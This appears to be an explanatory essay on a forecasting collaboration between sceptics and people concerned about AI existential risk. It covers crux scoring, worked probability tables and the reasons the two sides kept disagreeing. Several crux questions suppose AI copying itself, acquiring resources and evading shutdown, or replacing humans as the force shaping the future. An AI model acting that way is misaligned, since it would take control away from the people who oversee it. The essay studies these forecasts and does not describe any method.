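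The estimates may depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made people's estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities. But even a far weaker effect could change the apparent size of the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

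### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The 2023 collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested both suspicions more fairly. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly on the recommendation of people who worried about AI themselves.

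Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and each had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's views before they looked for cruxes together. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years.

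| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The least worried member of the concerned group still ended with a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Estimates changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously that spring. One sceptic doubled a forecast only because most other people's were higher.

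Another sceptic noticed a contradiction in their beliefs. They had said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. But someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried, so they raised the forecast tenfold. They later revised it again and admitted doing so with "very little in the way of logic".

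### Scoring a crux

A good crux is a question that has a reasonable chance of going either way and whose answer would change someone's beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A possible crux for her is whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| AI shows these abilities | Chance | Alice's new estimate | Change | Information gained |
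|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | +8 points | 0.00797 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | −4.3 points | 0.00266 |

The expected rise and the expected fall cancel out, as they must if Alice's beliefs are consistent. The score therefore measures the size of the change and ignores its direction. If *q* is her old estimate and *p* her new one, the information gained is:

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

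The logarithms are to base 10. They make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points. Weighting each result by its chance gives the crux's score:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217 for Alice. The crux scores about 2% of that, a small share but close to the scores of the concerned group's best cruxes.

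A second measure asks whether a crux would bring two people closer together. One of the best by this measure was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Here are the estimates of catastrophe from a typical pair of opponents, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

| Finding | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
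|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| AI has the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| AI lacks them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%. With that figure, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point on average, or by 5% on their logarithmic measure.

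That one-point narrowing comes entirely from using a compromise estimate of the chance that the abilities appear. With Yael's estimate of 31.5%, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own belief to move in either direction. With Blake's 15%, it would fall to 20.9. So the two should expect to agree more only to the extent that Yael has overestimated that chance. Blake would hardly move whatever the evaluators found, and the gap would widen if they found the abilities.

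### Evidence each side would accept

The sceptics' low scores don't mean they were closed-minded. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, and to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. These events scored poorly as cruxes because sceptics gave them a 1% chance or less. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". For a planner who needs sceptics' support after a warning, red flags probably matter more than the top-scoring cruxes.

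Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become more worried if the typical superforecaster did. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs in response.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The typical member of either group didn't think it mattered to the argument whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require tests of AI before release. Forecasters disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that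 people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, so they could see such growth and still disagree about the risk.

### Why they still disagreed

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the gap, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one important omission. The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

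Other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The groups start from different assumptions about new technologies | They disagree in similar ways about technologies other than AI |
| They distrust each other's expertise | Arguments persuade more people when nobody knows which side wrote them |
| Nobody gains by being right about 2100 | People move more on questions that resolve soon and pay for accuracy |
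| They reason soundly from different evidence | They converge once they have shared the evidence |

The debates fit the first explanation well. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of events that was unlikely to be completed. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought survival would require such a chain. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about which of these framings to use. But the collaboration covered only AI, and one commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects too. If not, the commenter suggested, that could be special pleading for an idea its members are attached to.

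Distrust would explain why each group cared so much about its own side's opinions. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers that "they seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might mean nothing. Giving more weight to your own side could be reasonable, because if a person whose judgment you trust becomes alarmed, they have probably seen something alarming. To separate the effect of distrust from that of weak arguments, organisers could give both groups the same arguments with the authors' names and allegiances removed.

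The evidence on incentives is thin. The institute paid people in the collaboration by the hour, so nobody lost money by being stubborn. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI progress while disagreeing about extinction. Weak incentives would produce that pattern, but so would different starting assumptions. A commenter who had taken part in the tournament thought the concerned group had a stronger motive to hold its position, because people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could move to 2% or 3% with little personal consequence. Such a motive is a reason to check the concerned group's arguments carefully, but it is not evidence about the risk itself.

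If the groups disagreed mainly because they had different evidence, eight weeks of sharing it should have brought them closer than it did. Some evidence is hard to share, though, such as years spent training AI systems or watching confident predictions fail. The discussions also produced few new facts about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own adversarial collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory held, but Blake and Yael had no experiment to run.

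The organisers picked the sceptics because they were sceptical, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence about the arguments than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random would be. One of the sceptics replied that they could still have raised their estimates by a few points if the debate had exposed flaws in their reasoning, and that it was informative that they hadn't.

### Whether people change their minds as they predict

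A crux's score depends on people's predictions of how future news would change their estimates, and the project gave some reason to doubt those predictions. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates when officials began paying attention to AI risk.

Their predictions also changed when they spent more time on them. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents, the second larger than the first, would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the group considered nearly the same question for about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below their starting point and implied that the incidents would lower the risk.

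Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but one, on whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, may have resolved already. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of this was 20%, and the concerned group's was 10%. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, which probably counts, depending on the question's exact wording. Neither group had expected the result to matter much. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. Someone could now ask the participants whether it changed their minds, although so much else has happened in AI since 2023 that they might struggle to isolate its effect. It would be better to ask them soon after each crux resolves.

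### Which side is optimistic

The collaboration did locate much of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would then surpass people at everything else, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

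Timing also explains a surprising agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The table shows each group's median probability that one of them would happen in a given period:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
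| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years differ by only ten points. But the groups would give very different advice to a strategist deciding what to do this decade, because the sceptics expect most of the danger to come more than 75 years from now.

The forecasters' failure to agree doesn't show which side was optimistic, because that also depends on the plan. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger is relying on the sceptics' slow schedule, while one that accepts a long and costly pause can justify it only if the risk is as high as the concerned group's 20%. Either government would be optimistic if it were too sure of the forecast its plan relies on.

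The two sides may not need to agree before they act. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk alarming, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies. That view is plausible for cheap precautions, but the estimates matter a great deal for expensive ones. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by two percentage points for a forecaster who puts it at 20%, and by about a hundredth of a point for one who puts it at 0.12%.
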